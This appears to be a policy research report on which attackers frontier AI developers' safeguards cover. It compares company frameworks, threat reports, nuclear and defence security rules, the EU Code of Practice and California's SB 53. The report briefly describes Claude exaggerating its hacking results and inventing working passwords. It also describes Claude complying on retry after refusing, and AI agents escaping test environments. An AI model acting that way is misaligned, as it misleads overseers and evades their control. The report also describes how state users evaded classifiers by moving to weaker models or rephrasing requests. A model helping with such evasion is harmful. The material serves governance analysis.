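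The argument that state threats are the government's job is stronger for theft than for misuse by a paying customer. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) propose giving developers more access to the government's penetration testing and staff vetting, which would help keep spies away from a model's weights. Neither measure does much about a state that pays for a subscription. In that case, the government could help most by telling the developer who the customer is.

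### A duty that nobody has accepted

Anthropic acknowledged in its February post that things had not gone as it hoped. Government action on AI safety had "moved slowly", and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It attributed this partly to its own evidence, because tests that could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold made a weak case for action by governments and rivals. Anthropic still considers government engagement necessary and achievable, and calls it a long-term project.

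The CAISI agreements of May, the executive order and the accord all came after that post, so the word "slowly" is now less fair, at least for cyber. But none of them makes anyone responsible for stopping state users.

The main objection to the argument follows from this. The developer, the White House and CAISI can all do what they undertook to do while a state attacker keeps its access to the model. Suppose a state laboratory opens accounts through a front company and uses them to work on a pathogen. The developer can point out that its policy only recommends protection against such a well-resourced user. The White House can point to the accord, which makes each company responsible for its own technology. CAISI may have tested the model before release and passed on what it found.

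The developer also chose to release the model knowing that no agency had taken on this task. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that AI companies should not have to coordinate US cyber defence alone, but that they are responsible for part of it, "especially given the threats their own technologies create". On this view, the duty comes partly from having created the risk. The third premise considers only who has the means, so it leaves this out.

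A good reply is that a company's promise to stop every state would protect nobody if the company could not keep it. The promise might even do harm, because officials who believed it would have less reason to act. Anthropic's alternative is to publish the gaps between its own safeguards and what it recommends to the industry, hoping that publicity will lead to better policy.

That reply justifies refusing to promise the impossible, but a company could still promise to look for state accounts, close them and report them to a named agency. The reply also depends on readers being able to see which attackers are excluded, and Anthropic removed its lists of covered and excluded attackers in the same revision.

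Leaving state threats to the government has its own risks, partly because the government is also a customer with military aims. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and judges whether a model meets it. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so outsiders cannot judge how well the vetting would keep out a hostile state.

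### How nuclear power and defence contracting split the duty

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts companies applying for a reactor licence from having to protect the plant against attack by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), regulators feared at the time that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

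Despite the exemption, a plant's private guards must be able to defeat, with high assurance, the attackers described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "design basis threat". *Design Basis Threat* (2007) includes several groups attacking from different directions, help from insiders, attackers willing to die, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The Commission bases the description on threat reviews it has conducted with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. The public can read the general description, but details such as exact weapons are secret. The Commission approves each plant's security plan and tests it with mock attacks.

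The 2007 rule defines attackers by what they can do, regardless of nationality or sponsor. The Commission distinguishes an attack too strong for the guards from an attack by an enemy state, so a foreign government's small sabotage team might fall within the guards' duty. Anthropic's 2025 security standard similarly covered untargeted state hacking but excluded state campaigns aimed at the company. However, Anthropic drew this line itself, with no agency assigned to handle the attacks it excluded.

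The line between attacks a nuclear plant must defend against and attacks left to the government is still open to dispute. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in a legal brief that the threat plants prepare for should not depend on what private guards can reasonably stop. GAO, Congress's audit office, told the Commission to write explicit criteria for deciding which attacks are beyond a private force. Critics also wanted plants to defend against aircraft. The Commission thought airports and airlines were better placed to prevent such attacks, so it at least identified who should act.

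Defence contracting puts more of the work on the firm. Mitch and colleagues describe how contractors with access to secret information must report on their security to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, while others must adopt cybersecurity standards as a term of their contracts. The government sets these requirements and can withhold contracts, and it does not exempt firms just because spies are an obvious danger to them.

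| | Nuclear power | Defence contracting | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The regulator, using intelligence | The government, by regulation and contract | Each developer |
| Who carries it out | The plant's operator and its guards | The contractor | Each developer |
| Who checks | The regulator, including by mock attacks | For classified work, a government security agency | The developer, an outside auditor under the accord, and voluntary government tests |

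Banking is a closer match for misuse of a chatbot than either of these industries, since both protect something from intruders. The Treasury lists the people and organisations under sanctions, and US banks must block any assets they hold for them. A similar list of front companies would give AI developers information they cannot easily gather themselves, although a state could set up new companies faster than officials found them.

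Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of governing AI developers' security. They rated government-enforced standards highest for protection against states and for compliance, but also as the most burdensome. They rated voluntary collaboration, which resembles the present American arrangement, lowest on security. These ratings are judgements, because there was too little public data to determine which existing regimes work best.

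Their cases also show that a government can take on a duty and later drop it. The United States had security standards for high-risk chemical plants, meant to prevent theft and sabotage. The legal authority for them expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

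## Comparing the exclusions with the state actors that developers report disrupting

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that robustness against misuse by states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. Three months earlier it had announced that it disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign. Threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI describe people caught breaking the companies' rules and how the companies responded. Many of those people appear to work for governments that the companies' frameworks barely mention.

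### The reported cases

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, labelled GTG-1002, that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Over ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, and it notified victims and the authorities.

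Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, weapons work and biology.

OpenAI's state-linked cases mostly involve propaganda. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two groups of accounts, one of which posed as Americans complaining that data centres raise electricity bills. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*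 (2026) announced a ban on Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

The table lists the main cases. Reports of an operation's scale often rely on the users' own documents, which the companies could not always verify.

| Case | Attribution | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 organisations targeted | Handful of intrusions, then bans |
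| GTG-20006, espionage | Russian, consistent with reports linking it to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations targeted | Mail stolen from at least eight before Anthropic disrupted the group |
| GTG-10007, espionage | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Bans and extra monitoring |
| GTG-34007, surveillance | Two units that Anthropic links to Iranian security agencies with high confidence | One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year | Anthropic banned 16 accounts |
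| GTG-50027, surveillance | Consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service | Monitoring system for about 25 million SIM cards | Ban, but the system still runs |
| GTG-87001, missiles | Group in northern Yemen, no government named | Three weapons programmes | Rocket test apparently failed, then bans |
| ChatGPT account, February 2026 | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement | Hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts | Ban, but one campaign apparently went ahead |
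| ChatGPT accounts, June 2026 | Probably China; one group probably a private firm with provincial government clients | Two groups, little public engagement | Bans |

### Why the frameworks and the reports can both be accurate

Most of these cases fall outside the frameworks because the harm was too small or of a kind they don't cover. GTG-1002's intrusions, for example, fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI also removed persuasion from that framework in 2025, so none of the propaganda cases it reported in 2026 counts as a failure under the framework. Anthropic's policy table has no row for users who want help with hacking. None of the three companies has a threshold specifically for surveillance or conventional weapons, although Anthropic's row on automated research mentions weapons development as one of several fields.

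The documents also serve different purposes. In a framework, a company promises what its safeguards will prevent, while in a threat report it describes what it noticed and stopped. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic caught it. Late detection is useful against espionage because the company can warn the victims and end the operation early. It is much less useful against a biological weapon, because the user may already have the answer they needed. A company could therefore be good at catching state users and still be right not to promise that its safeguards will stop them.

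Anthropic's clearest exclusion, in its 2025 policy, concerned theft of model weights, and the threat reports contain no case of such theft. Hackers did steal customers' access keys, and one Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model through companies that work with Anthropic. All of them failed, and Anthropic writes that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. This is weak evidence about whether a state could get in, since the group was after money and a successful theft by an intelligence service might leave nothing to report.

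For cyberattacks and propaganda, then, the contradiction mostly disappears. It doesn't disappear for biology.

### Biology, where the two overlap

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of biological research by people who used Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The first involved a state-funded project planned for a military research institute, and three of the others had links to state laboratories or national research programmes. Anthropic does not name the countries or institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm. But the cases show that government-backed laboratories gain access to released models through accounts, which none of the three frameworks addresses directly.

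The safeguards had different effects in each case:

- **Chikungunya virus.** A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further and found a reseller platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with military ties. It banned the accounts in May 2026.
- **Avian influenza.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models kept the work on two weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical.
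- **Orthopoxviruses**, the group that includes smallpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, because the proposal was about weakening a virus.
- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers worked largely unimpeded. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from an unsupported region.

Anthropic says the classifiers let the toxin work through "by design". They are meant to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These researchers were not novices and, as far as Anthropic could tell, were not making known weapons. Anthropic's choice in 2025 of which attacker to guard against therefore determined what its safeguards blocked in 2026.

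The September report also gives a reason for that choice, which the 2025 policy did not. Anthropic writes that it directed its safeguards mostly at novices because its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance for today's models, so it has released recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that restrict a much wider range of questions with both medical and military uses.

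This is close to an admission that the case for aiming safeguards only at novices no longer holds. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic's policy still requires only ASL-3-strength safeguards. Anthropic could therefore make Fable 5's wider restrictions as easy to get around as ASL-3 safeguards without breaking the policy.

Anthropic also concludes that classifiers alone are not enough, because a question about a toxin looks the same whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through trusted-user programmes that check both the person and the institution. This makes vetting, rather than jailbreak resistance, the main defence against state laboratories.

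The orthopoxvirus case also bears on Anthropic's 2025 argument, based on novices, that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The user was probably a trained scientist, and got a hypothesis, an experimental design and statistical plans in about an hour. This does not refute the argument, because a grant application is a long way from a weapon, but it suggests that an expert can get a lot of useful work out of a model before any monitoring system has much evidence to act on.

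The cases show that state laboratories use these products, so developers can't ignore those laboratories on the assumption that they don't. There is no evidence in these cases that Claude has helped a state build a biological weapon, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of adversary countries, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

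### What a ban does and does not show

The reports list only the operations that a company found, so they don't show how many it missed. If Anthropic catches fifty state-linked operations, those could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

The companies appear to miss some state actors. Of the nine propaganda cases in Anthropic's September report, two began with tips from outsiders. Investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to a domestic campaign in Kenya. Anthropic might never have found either on its own. Anthropic also agrees not to keep some customers' data. The reseller platform in the chikungunya case used a service with such an agreement, and after the bans its users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

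Bans are often temporary. The operator of that platform regained access within days. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that the company had already disrupted. The Malian surveillance system runs on local computers with a local model, so banning the consultant who built it ended only his access to Claude.

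Claude did not refuse consistently either. In one Chinese police case, it refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets. In another, it complied over many sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is using the cases to improve them.

Even so, the reports weaken the argument that developers can promise nothing useful about states. Both companies already look for state-linked accounts, close them and share what they learn with others, in some cases including governments. They could commit to this in their frameworks without claiming to catch everyone. At present they could stop without breaking any commitment to address state users.

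### How far to trust the attributions

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic called GTG-1002 a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification in its November 2025 report, which contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other investigators could compare with their own records. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups and methods, describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers back to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

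The later report is easier to check. It lists indicators for many of its cases, and some of the cases have outside support. Microsoft had already reported on a theft method that GTG-20006 used, and Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, had documented one of the surveillance companies in 2023. Anthropic also states how confident it is. It has only low confidence that the people who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself. It assesses that the Russian team that built drone swarm software were freelancers, although the team claimed government funding.

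Anthropic publishes the least about its biology cases, which matter most to the frameworks. It says this is because naming working scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a fair reason, but it means readers have to trust Anthropic's claims about state links.

OpenAI's wording is usually more tentative. In the June report it could not establish which institution one of the two groups belonged to. In an earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), it described job applicants whose behaviour matched known North Korean schemes but wrote that it could not determine their locations or nationalities. This matters for any exclusion based on nationality or sponsorship. If a company often can't tell whether a user works for a government after months of investigation, a classifier can't tell when the user asks a question, so a safeguard standard that covers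 criminals but not states can't treat the two differently.

The companies also have an interest in the findings. OpenAI's June report is about criticism of the industry's data centres, and in a large part of its September report, Anthropic accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. These interests are reasons to want independent confirmation, though they don't make the findings false. OpenAI does acknowledge that the propaganda exploited real public concerns.

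How much the models helped is also disputed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI found that most bad actors use AI to speed up old methods rather than to gain new offensive abilities. Anthropic agrees that the attacks it saw were familiar, but argues that AI now does the labour that used to separate well-funded state operations from everyone else, leaving intent as the main difference.

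If Anthropic is right, its old lists of attackers would be hard to apply today. The 2025 standard excluded about ten non-state groups because they could build new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. In 2026 the GTG-10007 operators, two of them undergraduates, used Claude in work that produced more than a dozen possible flaws of this kind in one month. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop a previously undocumented attack and broke into at least four websites. Neither was trying to steal model weights, but more than ten groups probably have that skill now.

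### What the reports could supply to a framework

Frameworks rely on assumptions about attackers, and threat reports are one of the few sources of evidence about real attackers. Several of the developers' assumptions could already be tested against the cases in Anthropic's September report.

| Assumption | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|
| Dangerous help takes weeks or months to extract | One researcher used Claude for several weeks, while another user got a full grant application in about an hour |
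| A ban is a serious setback | A reseller was back within days |
| Account checks keep banned users out | Operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lost one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved to a second |
| Strong safeguards on one model reduce the total risk | Some users moved to weaker Claude models, and a platform sent refused questions to a competitor's |
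| Few non-state groups can find new software flaws | Students and a lone activist did so with Claude's help |

The fourth row is relevant to marginal risk. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A developer could cite evidence like this, instead of guessing, to show which alternative a particular attacker would use.

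The Alibaba and Zhipu cases also involve an attacker that the frameworks mostly leave out, a company that trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026. It has found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied answers hardly mention those subjects. The copy has none of Claude's safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a promise to protect against such copying from its policy. It has built classifiers to detect the copying but has not restored the promise.

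None of the threat reports includes an estimate of how many operations the company misses, and they would be more useful if they did. A company could, for example, count how many of the operations reported by outsiders it had already found. If journalists and rival companies reported ten operations and it already knew about seven, it would be catching roughly 70% of the kind that outsiders can see. The rate for operations run by a careful intelligence service would be lower.

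Google's framework links safeguards to past misuse most directly, since it lets Google accept weaker safeguards where few people have tried to misuse comparable models. A low number of reported cases would be weak grounds for such a decision, because it can also result from poor detection.

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the GTG-1002 case was informing its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but did not name them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy still had no cyber threshold for users eight months later. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes feeding its findings into safeguards, enforcement and model training but does not mention that policy. OpenAI says its monitoring helps inform improvements to "models or policies". It also wants to agree with governments on a shared threat model for hacking, which would guide decisions about access and safeguards. It has not said whether that threat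 model, or the cases in its reports, will shape the new version of its Preparedness Framework.

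## Checking the choice of attackers against EU and US state law

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code of practice that requires them to specify which attackers they mean to stop from stealing model weights. The code does not require the same for safeguards on released models. California's frontier AI law does not require developers to name attackers, but its definition of catastrophic risk applies equally to helping a student and helping a foreign weapons programme.

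| | Attackers named | Who chooses the others | What the developer must write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, theft of weights | Insiders, and non-state groups of a stated size | The developer, who must include any others it expects | The goal and how its measures meet it, in a report to the regulator |
| EU Code, misuse of a released model | Only "malicious actors" | The developer, through its risk scenarios | Why the remaining risk is acceptable, in the same report |
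| California's SB 53 | None | The developer | A public framework, which need not name attackers |

### The Code's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health, security and fundamental rights. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, though following it is not conclusive proof. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Code's safety and security commitments.

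Developers who sign the Code must define a security goal that "specifies the threat actors that their security mitigations are intended to protect against". These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code defines the outsiders as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target. RAND describes the cybercrime syndicates in its OC3 class in almost the same terms. Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers and spies who have infiltrated the company, as well as AI models that copy out their own weights.

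Anthropic published its clearest list of excluded attackers in May 2025, two months before the Code appeared. A signatory that repeated the whole list today would risk breaching the Code.

| Attacker Anthropic excluded in May 2025 | Could a signatory's security goal leave it out? |
|---|---|
| State programmes that single out the company | Only if the developer does not expect them |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Only if the developer does not expect them, since they are stronger than the ten-person team in the definition |
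| Insiders with access to the systems that process the weights | No |

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report again left out sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers, but it described the company's defences, not its security goal. If Anthropic gave the regulator a security goal that left out the same attackers, that goal would not meet the Code.

How far the Code covers theft by states depends on how the word "expected" is read. On a strict reading, a signatory that expects intelligence services to try to steal its weights has to include them in its security goal and put in place measures that meet that goal. None of the three companies has claimed to do this. On a looser reading, the developer can decide which attackers its model is valuable enough to attract, because the Code ties the goal to the model's current and expected capabilities. Even then, it has to give the regulator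 a list of those attackers.

Google's recommended security level now adds measures against roughly the two groups the Code names, but Google can accept weaker security if comparable models are no better protected. The Code has a narrower exception, for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would presumably gain little by stealing the less capable model.

### Attackers who use the released model

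The Code requires deployment safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples, but it doesn't specify who the adversaries are. It covers attackers mainly through the risk scenarios that each developer writes to describe how its model might cause harm. The developer decides how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided they are "appropriate".

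These scenarios affect the tests. When developers measure what a model can do, they must at least match the skill of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" at drawing out its abilities. Matching a student is easy, but matching a state laboratory may require specialists, months of work and custom tools, so developers have a financial reason to leave the laboratory out of their scenarios. The Code reduces the effect of such omissions by requiring state-of-the-art techniques in every case. It also requires developers to test safeguards more thoroughly the more they rely on them, but it doesn't specify an attacker for the testers to match.

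The Code's descriptions of risk make it harder to consider only novices. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the risk includes lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and raising "the potential impact achieved". The first part fits novices, since an established state programme has already overcome those barriers, and the second fits capable attackers. A model that helped a state laboratory make a known pathogen deadlier would count even if no novice could use its advice. Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing a minimum, so a signatory that assessed only the help to novices would leave out part of what the Code requires. The Code's description of cyberattacks has the same two parts.

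Developers must also take account of what they learn from monitoring their models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that scientists linked to state laboratories were using Claude for biological research. After that report, it would struggle to defend a set of scenarios that left out state laboratories.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these rules. The report has to justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model, and give the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If a developer left out expert attackers because they would gain little from the model, evidence that they gain a lot would be one of these conditions, and the developer would have to update the report. Anthropic's June 2026 finding about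 Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers is evidence of that kind.

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials may therefore see an exclusion that outside researchers cannot.

### Comparison with similarly safe models

A signatory can skip some duties, including independent external evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for this. The developer must not foresee any materially different risk scenario, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

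A reference model must itself pose acceptable risk, and the developer must know its architecture, capabilities and safeguards well. Developers rarely know that much about a competitor's closed model, so in practice they will mostly use their own earlier models for comparison. By contrast, the marginal-risk clauses in the companies' own frameworks let a developer point to a rival's badly protected model.

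A developer's assumptions about attackers can carry over from the reference model to a new one. If a company wrote scenarios only about novices for its reference model and again considers only novices for a slightly weaker model, it will find no new scenario and can skip the external evaluators who might have raised one. Models already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as reference models without having gone through the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. The rule matters less for a company's most advanced models, which will usually score higher than the reference model on benchmarks.

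### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that concerns attackers. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, but Meta still has to comply with the Act (Euronews, 2025).

The obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), while developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, so two of the best-documented arguments about biological attackers concern models that still have this grace period. GPT-5 has no grace period because OpenAI released it five days after the rules began to apply.

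The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It began later that month with formal requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients.

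On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said investigations were a possible next step. Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

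These questions are mostly about the AI system as the attacker. None of the accounts mentions a question about which human attackers a developer leaves out. The Commission could easily ask that question, because a signatory should already have written down its security goal.

### Kind of help and size of harm in California

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

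- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves both a minimum size of harm and one of three kinds of conduct. The definition in the California Assembly's committee analysis of the bill also requires both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* instead presents the size of the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four separate alternatives, which would make expert-level help with weapons a catastrophic risk however little harm it threatened.

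In this definition, "expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. A student and a government virologist who get the same answer are in the same legal position. The definition exempts only the US federal government, for its lawful activities. An American defence laboratory that used a model lawfully would therefore be outside the definition, but a foreign one would not.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use this exclusion for information found in a textbook, but not for information available only from a competitor's chatbot. Under this definition, a developer cannot use one version of the marginal-risk argument, that a model adds little risk because other models already provide the same information.

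New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began with a narrower test. The bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The attacker matters again under such a test, because the probability of harm depends on who is likely to try and how likely they are to succeed. A developer could argue that an attack by a state programme was possible but not probable, since few such programmes exist. The developer could make this argument only if the final text, which New York settled in 2026, kept the test.

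### A state-backed user who gets expert-level help

Suppose a scientist at a foreign government's weapons institute opens an ordinary account. She asks a model why her attempts to produce a known pathogen keep failing, and it finds the fault as well as an experienced colleague could. Under SB 53, four points decide whether her case is a catastrophic risk:

1. **The help.** Expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon is on the list, whoever receives it.
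2. **Public sources.** Advice fitted to her particular failure is unlikely to be available in a similar form elsewhere.
3. **The user.** She works for a foreign government, so the exemption for federal activity does not apply.
4. **The harm.** There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Only the fourth point is in real doubt. The developer could argue that the model's contribution was not material because her institute would have solved the problem anyway. SB 53 does not define "materially". This is the familiar argument that capable attackers gain little, but here the developer would have to show that the model did little to improve this institute's actual chance of success. A general claim that novices gain more would not be enough.

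If the fourth point is met, the case falls within the legal definition whether or not the developer's voluntary framework covers her. The other documents lead to different answers.

| Document | Is her case covered? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if the model's contribution to large-scale harm is material |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes as a risk to assess, but whether the developer tests against someone like her depends on its scenarios |
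| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | For known weapons, only if her institute counts as a "relatively small" team |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | She is not a novice, so helping her does not count towards High, though safeguards for "users" in general would apply to her |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | Only if her institute has low to medium resources |

A developer does not have to stop an attacker just because the definition covers her. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and applies mitigations, and must follow it. The law sets no standard for how good the mitigations must be, so a developer could publish a framework that openly leaves out state programmes and still meet this duty.

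The law puts more pressure on a developer that is silent or vague. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company claimed to have its biological risks under control while knowing that its safeguards were built to stop students, its statement might be misleading, because the legal definition also includes scientists. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so quietly deleting a list of attackers from a legally required framework would be risky.

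If her weapon caused harm on the scale in the definition, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead if it is at least as strict, but they would still have to publish a framework. If a state stole the weights, the developer would have to report it under SB 53 only if the theft resulted in death, injury or another harm the law lists, but a signatory to the European Code has to report the theft of weights within five days of learning of it, even if no harm follows.

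Now suppose she works in her government's hacking unit and wants help breaking into a power grid. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it probably doesn't cover her case if she directs the attack herself. The Code does, because its description of cyber risk includes increasing the impact of hacking operations, whoever directs them. Even the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in which Claude did most of the tactical work, might not qualify under SB 53. A lawyer could argue that the humans involved still exercised meaningful oversight, and the campaign's known damage was far below California's threshold.

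### The compliance documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the framework California law requires of the company and the public summary of its framework under the Code. It takes much of its description of weapons and cyber risks from the Code, but where the Code uses "includes" to set a minimum, OpenAI writes "such as", so lower barriers and greater impact become examples. Its harm threshold mentions only deaths, while California also counts serious injuries, though OpenAI presents its death figure as part of a wider definition.

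The larger difference is between OpenAI's definition of risk and the tiers it uses to judge models. The definition covers greater impact for any malicious actor, including the scientist's institute, but the tiers depend on who gets the help. The lowest weapons tier includes lowering barriers for experts and gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters as an example. The quality of the help therefore matters under the law, while OpenAI mostly considers whether a novice could use it. OpenAI can still weigh other evidence before a release, but its tiers give it no reason to look closely at help for trained scientists working on known agents.

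OpenAI's public document has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. This gap particularly affects state users, because governments run many of the influence campaigns that OpenAI reports. The full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain the missing tiers.

The public document also does not list the thieves OpenAI means to stop. It describes controls against insiders and "unauthorized access" but does not specify how capable an outside attacker those controls should withstand. This omission is not a breach, because the Code requires the security goal in the report to the AI Office, not in the public summary. Still, readers of the public document cannot tell whether OpenAI's goal includes stopping national governments.

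Anthropic separates its legal duties from its voluntary policy more sharply. In a footnote to version 3.4, it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks". An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but fall far short of Anthropic's. The actors in the voluntary policy, such as "relatively small teams", may therefore differ from those Anthropic considers when it assesses risk under the law.

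The same separation may explain why the Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Cyberattacks are one of the Code's four specified risks, so Anthropic has to define tiers for them somewhere. Any tiers it has set must be in its compliance documents, which are the place to look for the kind of hacker Anthropic has in mind.

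## Writing and auditing a statement of which attackers a safeguard stops

Regulators, outside reviewers and a company's own staff can check a claim about safeguards only if some test result would show the claim to be false.

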